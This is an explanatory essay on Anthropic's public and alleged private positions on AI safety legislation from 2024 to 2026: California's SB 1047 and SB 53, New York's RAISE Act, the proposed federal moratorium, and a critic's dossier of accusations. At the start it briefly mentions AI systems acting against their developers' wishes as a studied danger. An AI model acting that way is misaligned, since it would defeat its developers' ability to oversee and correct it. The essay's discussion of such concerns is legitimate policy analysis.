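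Readers also noticed that the letter discussed only people misusing AI. It did not mention AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, which many in the community consider the greater danger and which Anthropic's own researchers study.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly.

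Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom. The blog Astral Codex Ten published an account of the fight based on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill. It pointed out that opponents had complained that the bill might burden small developers, and that nobody had wanted to reject it for regulating too few models. It attributed the veto to wealthy opponents in the technology industry, especially the investor Ron Conway. Conway had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, giving $200,000 to that campaign, and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. This is one side's account, and the link between Conway's help and the veto is an inference.

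Neither explanation has much to do with Anthropic. The company had not asked legislators to cover smaller models, and it told Newsom that the focus on large developers was a strength of the bill. Two years later, amid alarm about AI systems behaving unexpectedly, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

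### Whether Anthropic supported the bill

Critics say that the August letter did not formally support the bill, and on a literal reading they are right. The July letter's subject line ended with "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", while the August one had only the bill's number and its author's name. Anthropic said it was laying out the pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision, but did not ask him to sign the bill. It also advised him on regulation "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". Even one reader who welcomed the letter and found its concerns fair wished that Anthropic would endorse the bill, and suspected that conflicts of interest partly explained why it had not.

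Others took Anthropic's position as support. Campus Technology reported it as support with reservations. Astral Codex Ten, whose sources had good reason to resent Anthropic for letting them down, wrote that the company "dithered" over an earlier version of the bill but ultimately supported it. The blog listed OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents, and its author was most excited by Elon Musk's endorsement.

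The letter helped the campaign for the bill even though it did not ask Newsom to sign. Opponents had argued that the bill was unworkable and would cripple innovation. Anthropic, which trained frontier models and would have to obey the law, told the governor that the burden was feasible and that its worries about innovation had greatly diminished. An advocacy group would have been much less credible on that point. But an explicit request to sign would have made the same point and left Newsom less room to treat Anthropic as undecided. Unless Anthropic really was undecided, it is hard to see what it would have lost by adding one.

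Max Tegmark argued that the requests in Anthropic's July letter gave hostile committees more chances to kill the bill. Heavy amendments can have that effect because legislative leaders can send a rewritten bill back to committees that have already approved it. The timing also looked bad, because the bill had been public since February and Anthropic sent its requests when only one Assembly committee remained.

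But that committee passed the bill, and the full Assembly approved it about two weeks later. If Anthropic was trying to trap the bill in committee, it failed. If it simply wanted to kill the bill, it could have opposed it openly, as its three largest rivals did. This does not settle Anthropic's motive, because it would have lost far more goodwill in the AI safety community through open opposition than its rivals did. But a simpler explanation for the long list is that Anthropic disliked much of the bill.

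### The claim about Amazon

Some critics claim that Amazon was behind Anthropic's request to drop the customer checks. Amazon, which runs the world's largest cloud computing business, had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by then. The bill would have required Amazon to carry out the checks and to be able to shut down computing for the customers they covered. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the pricing rule, another burden on cloud companies. The checks had little to do with how Anthropic tested its own models, so it is reasonable to ask why it objected to them.

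This shows that Amazon had a motive and a relationship with Anthropic, but not that it asked for anything. Proof would be something like a message from Amazon, a draft with Amazon's edits, or testimony from someone who took part in the discussions. Neither the August letter nor Amodei's later account of the bill contains such evidence.

There are also innocent explanations. Anthropic said that the checks duplicated federal requirements, and the LessWrong writer who criticised much of the July letter was also willing to drop them if the federal rules were solid. Legislators kept the checks. In August, Anthropic mentioned them in half a line, in a list of miscellaneous issues, and concluded that the bill was probably worth having. If Amazon had been pressing Anthropic hard about them, Anthropic would probably have objected more strongly.

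Amodei has since disclosed that he talked to various companies in 2024 to understand their concerns about the bill. Amazon's concerns could have ended up in the letter that way, without anyone giving Anthropic an order. This version of the claim is more plausible and less damning, but it still lacks direct evidence.

### Amodei's account in December 2026

Amodei gave his own account in a long post on X around December 6, 2026, as part of his reply to critics. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes the full post in Chinese translation.

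By his account, Anthropic quickly concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supported it. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not count as large. All the large companies detested the bill, and he is fairly sure that the original version never had a chance. Anthropic agreed with many of the ideas behind it and tried to find a compromise.

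Amodei says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He read it repeatedly, studied its sceptics' arguments, sketched several alternative designs, discussed them with its authors, and wrote most of the July letter himself. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. He thinks this nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic would not concede more. Anthropic published a letter of cautious support, and he phoned Newsom to repeat its position. He also says an unnamed investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

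Much of this is private, so outsiders cannot check it. That includes the phone call, which might matter more than the letter. If Amodei told Newsom plainly to sign the bill, the complaint about the subject line would be much weaker. But Amodei says only that he restated Anthropic's position, and Anthropic had said in writing that it was not certain.

The two letters partly fit his account. In July, Anthropic argued that a shorter bill would win more allies, which is consistent with seeking a compromise. "Cautious support" is a generous but not false description of the August letter.

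They fit less well with his claim that Anthropic was seeking the strongest bill it could get. In its July letter, Anthropic opposed pre-harm enforcement mainly as bad policy, because nobody yet knew what a good safety plan looked like. It did not say that it wanted the stronger bill but doubted it could pass. In August, with most of the fines gone, it still warned Governor Newsom, who was already under pressure to veto the bill, that court orders and audits might lead to overreach. A company that privately wanted those powers had no need to give that warning. The more natural reading is that Anthropic took the respectable position that a weaker bill was both better and more likely to pass, rather than reluctantly giving up a stronger one.

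Anthropic made this reading more likely in September 2025, when it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". In August 2024 it had told Newsom that SB 1047 required flexible plans and let each company decide the details. The complaint might apply to the July version, with its official guidance, but it doesn't describe the bill Newsom vetoed well.

The political argument is harder to settle. Amodei may well be right that the original bill was doomed, since even the weakened one failed. But that failure also means the concessions did not achieve their purpose. Musk's company xAI, which Astral Codex Ten counts among the big AI companies, supported the bill. If xAI was big enough to meet Amodei's condition, then meeting it was not enough for the bill to become law.

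Amodei also argued in 2026 that the AI safety community had unintentionally helped to create a lasting coalition against AI regulation by pushing too strong a bill and making the argument too tribal on social media. He had made a similar complaint in the August letter, where he wrote that the bill's proponents underrated the importance of avoiding needless burdens "until very late in the process". The public does not seem to have split into camps. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. But the coalition Amodei describes consists mainly of investors, companies and politicians, whom a popular bill can still provoke.

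## 2025: the RAISE Act, the state-law moratorium and SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic took positions on three more legislative proposals in 2025. It opposed a proposal by Republicans in Congress to ban states from regulating AI. It criticised a bill passed by New York's legislature, which included some of the powers that California had given up. It endorsed SB 53, Senator Wiener's milder follow-up to SB 1047 in California.

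### Amodei's essay against the moratorium

The proposed moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. It was part of President Trump's main policy and spending package. Amodei criticized it in a New York Times essay while the package was before the Senate, and Reuters covered the essay on June 5 in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025).

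The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes much of it. Amodei sympathised with wanting to avoid a patchwork of inconsistent state laws that might hold America back in competing with China. But he thought AI was moving much too fast for a ten-year ban, since it could change the world fundamentally within two years. Without a federal plan, he said, the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

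Instead, he wanted a national transparency standard that would require developers to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies and their plans for reducing risk, and disclose how they responded to the test results. He wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome", and should give way to the national standard once it existed.

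Critics objected mainly to the line about state laws. One argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that it ruled out the mandatory audits Amodei had requested in 2023, any rule requiring developers to follow their own safety plans, and even the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic had promised to support.

The critic is right that audits go beyond transparency. A law limited to transparency can require a company to disclose whether it hired an auditor, but not to hire one. The critic is also right about SB 1047, because Anthropic's version kept the outside audits and made developers share liability for catastrophes. The critic's point about safety plans is weaker. A transparency law can reasonably punish a developer that publishes a plan and then ignores it, as SB 53 does, because the developer has misled the public.

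Amodei has since said that the risks were too unclear in those years for stricter laws. The essay partly supports this claim, because in it he presented transparency as a way for lawmakers to learn whether stricter laws were needed. But Congress would have had to pass a transparency law, study what companies disclosed and then pass a stronger law while AI was, by his own estimate, perhaps two years from transforming the world.

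Amodei was also trying to persuade a Republican Senate, and he praised Trump's policies on chip exports and AI infrastructure in the same essay. Senators who expected only light state laws had less reason to ban them. That may explain the wording, though he has not given it as his reason.

Critics have much less to complain about in Anthropic's position on the moratorium, which would have blocked every state law discussed below. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, count two failed attempts in Congress to bar state AI regulation in 2025. In a December 2026 post, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic put a lot of resources into fighting such attempts, mostly in private.

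### The RAISE Act as New York passed it

On June 12, a week after the essay, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, by 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Alex Bores, an Assembly member with a master's degree in computer science who had worked at an AI startup, wrote the bill. He told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, that he had sent all the major developers a first draft in August 2024 and another in December, and received edits each time. He published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

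In his opinion piece *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores argued that competition wears down safety testing. He imagined a company that spends six months testing a model while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so next time it also tests for three months, then two, then one. Anthropic made much the same argument when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without a law, developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes.

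In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause. A large developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol that would "appropriately reduce the risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage from certain causes. It would have had to describe its tests in detail, keep results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if nobody had been hurt.

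RAISE left out much of what Anthropic had disliked in SB 1047. It created no new agency and did not require cloud companies to check their customers. Legislators had also dropped the audits, and a reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that they had cut the whistleblower protections only days before the vote.

But RAISE restored fines for violations that had not yet caused harm, which Anthropic had worked hardest to limit in 2024. If a developer's plan included no test of whether its model could help with biological weapons, New York could have argued that the plan did not appropriately reduce the risk and asked a court to fine the developer. The final SB 1047 would only have allowed an order to improve the plan. Mowshowitz still regarded RAISE as mainly a transparency bill. He thought it was not enough on its own but strongly supported it.

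### Jack Clark's objections and the reply from Bores

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill on X within days of the vote. He said that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and that it had improved, but that he still had concerns. According to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, the company had not taken an official position. Bores replied publicly that much of Clark's post was misleading or inflammatory. He was also surprised that Clark said so little about the dangers Anthropic usually stressed.

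Clark thought several key definitions were too broad or unclear, especially that of a safety incident. He thought that, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, these definitions would lead developers to send the state many unnecessary reports and be distracted from real problems. Bores answered that financial companies already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that a short initial report was enough.

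The bill's text mostly supports Bores. To be reportable, an incident short of actual critical harm had to be one of four listed kinds and also provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Mowshowitz's sample report was two sentences long. Clark had a better case about the list, which included any unauthorised use of a frontier model. That must happen constantly, if only because people share passwords. A company would have had three days to decide which cases showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and a cautious legal department might have reported them all. Still, hearing quickly about a stolen model would be worth receiving many needless two-sentence reports.

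Clark also complained that a developer might not get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted. Bores said that a right to correct violations would make enforcement "effectively toothless". He had a good point, because a developer that can always fix its plan after being caught has little reason to get it right beforehand. But "appropriately reduce the risk" is vague, and a developer acting in good faith could not have been sure that its plan was good enough. Legislators could have met both concerns by letting developers correct minor faults but not serious ones.

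Clark's general position was the same as Amodei's in the New York Times. He wanted state laws to be limited to transparency and, ideally, wanted a single national rule. Critics later claimed he had also lobbied for a national rule in private. RAISE went beyond transparency because it set a standard for safety plans and banned some releases.

### Whether the fines threatened smaller companies

Clark's most disputed claim was that New York could impose multi-million dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". Some critics in the AI safety community called the part about smaller companies a lie.

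The bill's main duties applied only to large developers, those that had spent at least $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. Institute for Law & AI (2025) commented that very few startups have computing budgets that large. A model made by distillation (training it to copy a stronger model's abilities) could count as a frontier model at a cost of only $5 million, but a company that had spent just that much would still have been $95 million short of the large-developer threshold.

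Clark may have meant companies that were small only by comparison with Google or OpenAI. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to do large training runs but has no revenue. The maximum fines did not depend on a company's size, so they would have hurt such a company more. A first fine of $10 million would equal 10% of training costs for a developer that had spent $100 million on training, but 1% for one that had spent $1 billion.

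That would have been a fair criticism of how the fines were set, but Clark didn't write that, and most people would take "smaller companies" to mean ordinary startups. Lobbyists were already encouraging the belief that the bill would affect them. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that the bill wouldn't require any of those startups to do anything.

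Clark's point about minor violations was more defensible. Bores said that courts typically reserve the largest fines for severe cases, which is reassuring but does not rule out a large fine for a small mistake. Clark's claim about smaller companies was misleading, but whether it was a lie depends on which companies he had in mind, which his critics could not know.

One LessWrong writer went further, arguing that no sensible strategy for Anthropic would involve opposing and misrepresenting this bill, and that staff who worked on making its models more capable should stop. "Opposing" was too strong, since Anthropic had no official position on the bill. But the governor had not yet decided on it, and lobbyists were looking for arguments against it. Clark's thread was useful to them because it came from a company known for worrying about AI risk.

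### The version Governor Hochul signed

New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill after the legislature passes it and sign it on the understanding that legislators will amend it later, as Kathy Hochul did with RAISE. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing to replace the text with a near copy of California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September. She treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors won some concessions before she signed on December 19.

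The table compares the main terms.

| | RAISE as passed in June | SB 53 | RAISE as agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Must appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm | Developer chooses its own methods and must then follow them | Same, but with more detail on how it will handle risks |
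| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | Lower | Lower |
| New whistleblower protections | No | Yes | No |
| State oversight | Existing agencies | Existing agencies | A new office that can add transparency rules |

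The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline, which also applied when a developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred, but lost the ban on dangerous releases and the test based on computing costs. City & State points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors but have little revenue, and that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenues. The new revenue test therefore addressed the more reasonable version of Clark's worry about smaller companies, but it did so by exempting low-revenue developers from the main duties, however dangerous their models. Amodei later cited both state laws as good examples of protecting smaller companies, according to Lawfare, which adds that startups dispute how much the revenue test helps them.

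Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This resembles Clark's complaint about unclear definitions, but other companies and trade groups were pressing her too. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, also links Hochul's changes to industry lobbying. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably preferred the SB 53 model because it was less likely to provoke the industry. The changes brought New York's law close to one that Anthropic had already endorsed,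 but none of this shows that Anthropic asked her for them.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for the law after Hochul signed it. Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, as saying that the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". By then, support for RAISE could no longer affect whether it became law. The signed law kept the 72-hour deadline, so Anthropic had either changed its mind about it or never considered it a serious obstacle.

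Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by investors and AI companies, had already chosen Bores's campaign for Congress as its first target. Amodei says Anthropic funded groups that opposed Leading the Future, so the company was on Bores's side in that fight despite their argument over his bill.

### What SB 53 required and what it left out

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group of academics and industry experts to advise him on AI policy. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener designed SB 53 to follow it. The bill would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each powerful new model before releasing it. They would also have to report serious incidents and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used only internally. The state could fine a developer that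 broke its own published commitments.

SB 53 left out most of the parts of SB 1047 that went beyond disclosure. It did not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and it did not require cloud companies to check their customers. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

SB 53 was weaker in some ways than the law Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, which included both audits and liability after harm. Critics who call SB 53 weak can therefore judge it against Anthropic's own proposal.

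SB 53 covered more than that proposal did before a model's release, when the model can be dangerous even if only the company's staff are using it. It also protected employees who reported violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Anthropic had asked for narrower protections in 2024, but in September 2025 it listed these among the bill's achievements. These protections may be weaker than they appear. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use them and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

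### Whether Anthropic's endorsement came early enough

On Monday, September 8, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Wiener had narrowed the bill the week before, and the legislature had to send it to Newsom by Friday, September 12, according to KQED. That left almost no time for the endorsement to improve the text.

Anthropic did name three improvements it wanted. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and precautions, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. The request for more detail contrasts with July 2024, when Anthropic asked California to relax the rules on describing tests. But it presented all three improvements as future work and did not make its support depend on any of them.

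The endorsement came early enough to help the bill become law. Large business and technology groups still opposed the bill, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before. This time Anthropic said plainly, "We encourage California to pass it", which it had not done with SB 1047. Newsom signed the bill later that month. He might well have signed it anyway, since it followed the advice of his own working group, but a frontier developer's support made it harder for opponents to argue that the rules were unworkable.

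In October 2025, after White House adviser David Sacks had attacked Anthropic, Amodei published a statement about the company's relations with the Trump administration. He said Anthropic had withheld support for SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest developers, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Exempting ordinary startups probably did little harm to safety, since they don't train frontier models. But the bill's revenue test could also exempt a lab like Safe Superintelligence from most of the law.

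### Amodei's claim that Anthropic wanted a stronger bill

Amodei gave critics a different account of SB 53 in late 2026. He said in October that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and was not what limited the bill. In his December post, he added that Anthropic had earlier worked on a stronger draft, which contributed to the bill. Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would support the bill or stay neutral.

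Some evidence from the time supports him. KQED linked to a Politico article about the September amendments, whose web address mentions "apparent input from OpenAI" and others, which fits his claim that Wiener was making concessions to another large company. Amodei also told KQED on the day of the endorsement that SB 53 could go further, and Anthropic's three suggested improvements show that he had specific changes in mind.

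Wiener's public comments are weaker evidence. He called Anthropic "a courageous and steadfast champion for innovating safely and responsibly", and said that nobody had to wonder where it stood on safety, unlike with many AI companies. He is unlikely to have said that about a company he thought had gutted his bill. But he was thanking his first large corporate supporter four days before a deadline, and his statement did not mention any drafts. The stronger draft would be much better evidence, especially if it were dated and Wiener's office confirmed receiving it.

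Even if the claim is true, the stronger bill was probably a transparency bill too. That June, Amodei had asked states to legislate narrowly on transparency, and Clark had criticised New York's bill by the same standard. Two of Anthropic's three requests in September were about who had to disclose information and how much, and the third would have let regulators update the rules. The three requests did not include audits or the power to block a release.

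RAISE is harder to reconcile with Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic sought the strongest laws it could get. The New York legislature had already passed the bill by large margins, so it needed only the governor's signature. Amodei says that a bill like this needs at least one large company to be neutral, and by 2025 he was counting Anthropic as large, so Clark could have helped by saying nothing. Amodei might reply, perhaps correctly, that New York also needed a second large company, as he says California did, and that Hochul was always going to weaken the bill. But the sponsors won a 72-hour deadline and a new oversight office from her, so a law stronger than SB 53 was politically possible in New York. Amodei's December post covers SB 1047, SB 53 and the stricter state bills of 2026, but does not mention RAISE.

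## November 2025: a dossier of accusations and the argument over its evidence

On November 28, 2025, Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance nonprofits, published a long LessWrong post called "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy". He gathered most of the existing complaints about Anthropic's lobbying, including the claim about Amazon and the accusation that Jack Clark had lied about New York's RAISE Act, and added several that nobody had reported before. Some of the new claims, if true, were more serious than anything in the public record, but they came from people Samin did not name.

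### Samin's thesis and his questions for staff

Samin argued that Anthropic's leaders tell different people different things, and that whenever they change their minds, they end up closer to OpenAI. He thought the pattern was better evidence than any single incident. If the leaders were just learning about a new field, their views should become stricter about as often as looser. A steady drift towards whatever helps the company compete suggests that competition is the reason.

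This is a sensible test, but it needs a fair sample of the company's changes of position, which a list of accusations doesn't provide. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, whose whistleblower protections were broader than those the company had wanted in 2024.

Beyond policy, Samin accused the company of releasing frontier models after leading early investors to expect it wouldn't, weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without saying so, relying on weak governance, and hiding non-disparagement agreements.

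He wrote mainly for Anthropic's employees, who he thought would put more pressure on the company if they saw all the evidence together. He asked those who make its models more capable to consider stopping, or else to push for stronger governance. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread of his brief posts, he also said he had no strong view on people doing alignment work at Anthropic, but asked them not to advance its AI's capabilities.

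He also gave employees a list of questions. Why does Anthropic keep opposing the kinds of regulation that would slow everyone down? Does Clark act alone or with the other leaders? What evidence would make you quit, and can you write it down in advance? The last question is a good one even for an employee who thinks Samin is wrong about everything else, because a limit you set for yourself in advance is harder to explain away than each incident as it happens.

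### The charges that rest on public documents

Anyone can check many of Samin's policy charges against public documents. He contrasted Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, which called for mandatory tests, with a later essay in which Amodei asked states to stick to transparency. He also cited both of Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 and Clark's posts about RAISE. These documents show that Anthropic asked for less in 2024 and 2025 than its chief executive had in 2023.

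Anthropic had objected that California's proposed Frontier Model Division would lack first-hand experience of building frontier models. In one of his better arguments, Samin replied that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, had hired people with that experience. A state office in Sacramento might have found it harder to hire them.

He was less reliable on what Anthropic had asked for in its July 2024 letter. He wrote that the company opposed "any form of pre-harm enforcement whatsoever", even audits of whether developers followed their own safety and security protocols (SSPs). But under Anthropic's proposals, the state could still have sued a developer that failed to publish an SSP, ignored it or lied about it, and could have acted when a catastrophe was imminent.

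Under Anthropic's proposal, if a developer had promised in its SSP to test whether a model could help make biological weapons and then skipped the test, California could have sued before anyone was hurt. Anthropic also kept the bill's outside audits.

Anthropic's wording may have contributed to the mistake. In the letter's summary, it described the remaining enforcement as "limited to honesty and transparency". It mentioned failure to carry out an SSP and imminent risk only in the detailed list of changes. Samin quoted from the general part of the letter. Elsewhere in his post he made a milder claim, that the Attorney General could sue only if critical harm had occurred or was imminent. That is closer to correct but still omits lawsuits over a missing, ignored or misrepresented SSP.

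Samin also wrote, incorrectly, that Anthropic "advocated against a requirement to develop SSPs". In the letter, Anthropic wrote that companies spending more than $100 million on a model "should be required to establish and publish an SSP". In the passage Samin quoted as evidence, Anthropic was objecting to a different rule, that SSPs must meet standards set by the state.

Anthropic wanted the law to require a plan without requiring that the plan be good. That is a strong criticism, and Samin came close to making it. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has every reason to object to that position, and doesn't need to claim that Anthropic opposed the plans themselves.

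Samin made two smaller errors about the same bill. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to remove the whistleblower protections, but it had asked to narrow them for employees and remove them only for contractors. He also counted five of its requests as fully met, three as partly met, and only one, on the deadline for reporting incidents, as refused. But legislators had refused several others, including its request to drop customer checks by cloud companies. Samin used his count to argue that Anthropic had withheld formal support after getting nearly everything it asked for, when it had got about half, including most of what it wanted on enforcement.

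All four errors make Anthropic look worse than the documents do. They don't show that Samin was dishonest, and his broader complaint about SB 1047 is still valid. But they matter when judging his other claims. In summarizing documents that readers can check, he sometimes turns "wanted much less of this" into "wanted none of this", and he may have done the same with conversations that they can't check.

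### The claims from unnamed sources

Samin wrote that he was withholding most of his sources for the new information to protect them. He was confident they knew what they were talking about, and he had seen supporting documents "in some cases". He said he had left out some information because he could not verify it with several independent sources or because it might have identified someone. But he attached the same footnote to all the new claims, so readers cannot tell which ones he had seen supporting documents for.

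Three of these claims were about lobbying on laws and codes outside California.

**Mandatory safety plans in Europe.** According to Samin, European policymakers and nonprofit staff reported that Anthropic's representatives had opposed government-required RSPs in private meetings, allegedly using the same talking points as OpenAI's representatives.

This may or may not contradict Anthropic's public position. In its July 2024 letter, the company supported a duty to have a plan but opposed letting the state decide what was in it. Its representatives were consistent if they told European officials the same thing, but if they opposed any duty to have a plan, they contradicted what the company had said in California. Samin's summary doesn't make clear which they did, and he missed the same distinction when he described the letter.

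The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Samin reported that in May 2025, somebody had told members of Anthropic's board and of its Long-Term Benefit Trust about a concern that the company planned to coordinate with other big AI developers "in an attempt to weaken or kill the code".

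Even if this account is accurate, it shows only that somebody was worried about a plan, not that the plan existed or that Anthropic acted on it. Later in the post, though, Samin listed lobbying against the code among Anthropic's "unambiguously bad actions", a much stronger claim than the one he had reported. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the finished code. That makes an attempt to block the code look less likely, but it does not rule out that Anthropic first helped to weaken it.

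**Preemption.** Samin wrote that Clark tried in December 2024 to push Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, towards federal preemption of state AI laws. This is the most specific of the three claims, with a month and two names.

A commenter replied that Samin's claim about Clark was impossible to evaluate without more context. The commenter suggested that Obernolte, who led a House task force on AI at the time, might already have been planning to push for preemption, and that Clark might have been responding to those plans. If Samin meant that Clark had come up with the idea and pitched it to Congress, the commenter was very doubtful. The commenter also had no strong view on preemption in the abstract, because nearly everything depends on which state laws Congress removes and what it replaces them with.

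In 2025, Amodei publicly asked for a national transparency standard that would override state laws, and Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that frontier AI safety was best handled federally "instead of a patchwork of state regulations". If Clark privately asked Obernolte for a national standard that preempted state laws, he was about six months ahead of the company's public position. His request would be a scandal only if he asked Obernolte to block state laws without a national standard to replace them, which would be something like the moratorium that Anthropic fought the following year.

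Samin also wrote that Anthropic's leaders first told employees that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible, and softened their opposition to SB 1047 only after staff pushed back. He suggested that Anthropic had supported limits on exporting AI chips to stop OpenAI from getting Saudi investment, rather than for the safety reasons it gave. He called this second claim somewhat speculative and admitted that he had not confirmed it with several independent sources, though his own rule was to leave such claims out.

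### Rumours that nobody would put on the record

Similar reports had appeared before Samin's. In 2024, soon after Anthropic's July letter, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that a few people in Washington and the EU had described the company as more firmly against regulation in private than in public, and had said the same about other companies. The commenter had tried to get them on the record about what Anthropic had said and at which meeting, ideally with a name attached but without one if necessary, but they declined.

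Another commenter had heard similar things, and also that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to put undue pressure on others who cared about safety. Samin quoted a Time article whose sources said that AI companies that called for regulation at hearings often favoured very permissive or voluntary rules in private. The sources were describing several companies, and Time did not report what Anthropic had asked for.

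How much these reports count for together depends on whether they come from independent sources. Suppose you start with a 50% estimate that Anthropic privately lobbied against mandatory safety plans, and that a report like this is twice as likely to surface if it did than if it didn't. One report raises your estimate to 67%, and three independent reports raise it to 89%. But if all three come from the same annoyed official, who told several friends, your estimate should stay at about 67%. People in Washington, Brussels and the AI safety community repeat what they have heard, and nobody outside can tell how many separate witnesses there are.

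The sources may have had good reasons to stay anonymous. An official who repeats what a company said in a private meeting may not get another meeting, and an employee who does so may lose their job. Their refusal to go on the record is therefore not much evidence that the reports are false, but it does leave Anthropic with nothing specific to answer.

Samin's own post included an example of unreliable second-hand evidence. He quoted an Anthropic employee as having talked, in a private conversation in early 2023, about staying near the front of the pack but not at the very front. A reader pointed out that the quotation was another person's summary, from memory, of what an employee had said. Samin first labelled it an approximate recollection, then deleted it and apologised. Another commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic intended to stay 18 or 24 months behind the frontier, but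 the employee later denied saying it.

Readers could correct the quotation because its source was a known member of the forum whom they could ask, but they had no way to do this for the claims about Europe or Obernolte.

### Richard Ngo's objection

The most prominent criticism of the post came from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. He agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that somebody should collect the evidence. But he thought Samin was mainly trying to lower trust in Anthropic, when he should have tried to work out what was going on there. He advised people to use the post as a collection of links and ignore most of the story Samin had built around them.

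Ngo's main complaint was that "untrustworthy" is too vague. Samin never said whether he meant less trustworthy than other AI companies, than companies in general, or than an ordinary person. Ngo thought a good critic should name a standard and show how the company fell short of it. He also wanted Samin to consider how often the leader of an AI company has to change his mind for honest reasons.

When Samin asked for specific examples, Ngo listed six statements where he could not tell evidence from inference. One was that Clark "would have known" that his claim about smaller companies was false. Another was that Anthropic was now "basically just as focused" on selling products as OpenAI was. Ngo said that to know this, you would want to compare things like headcount, computing power and how executives spend their time. He could not tell whether Samin had such information or was inferring it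 from the fact that both companies sell products.

This is a fair criticism of many of the charges, but the policy charges are easier to defend than Ngo's comment suggests. Amodei told senators in 2023 that models should have to pass safety tests before release. Anthropic's founders also justified the company partly by the influence it would have over rules. Samin did compare the company with these standards, which Anthropic had set itself, but he buried the comparison in a long list of other complaints.

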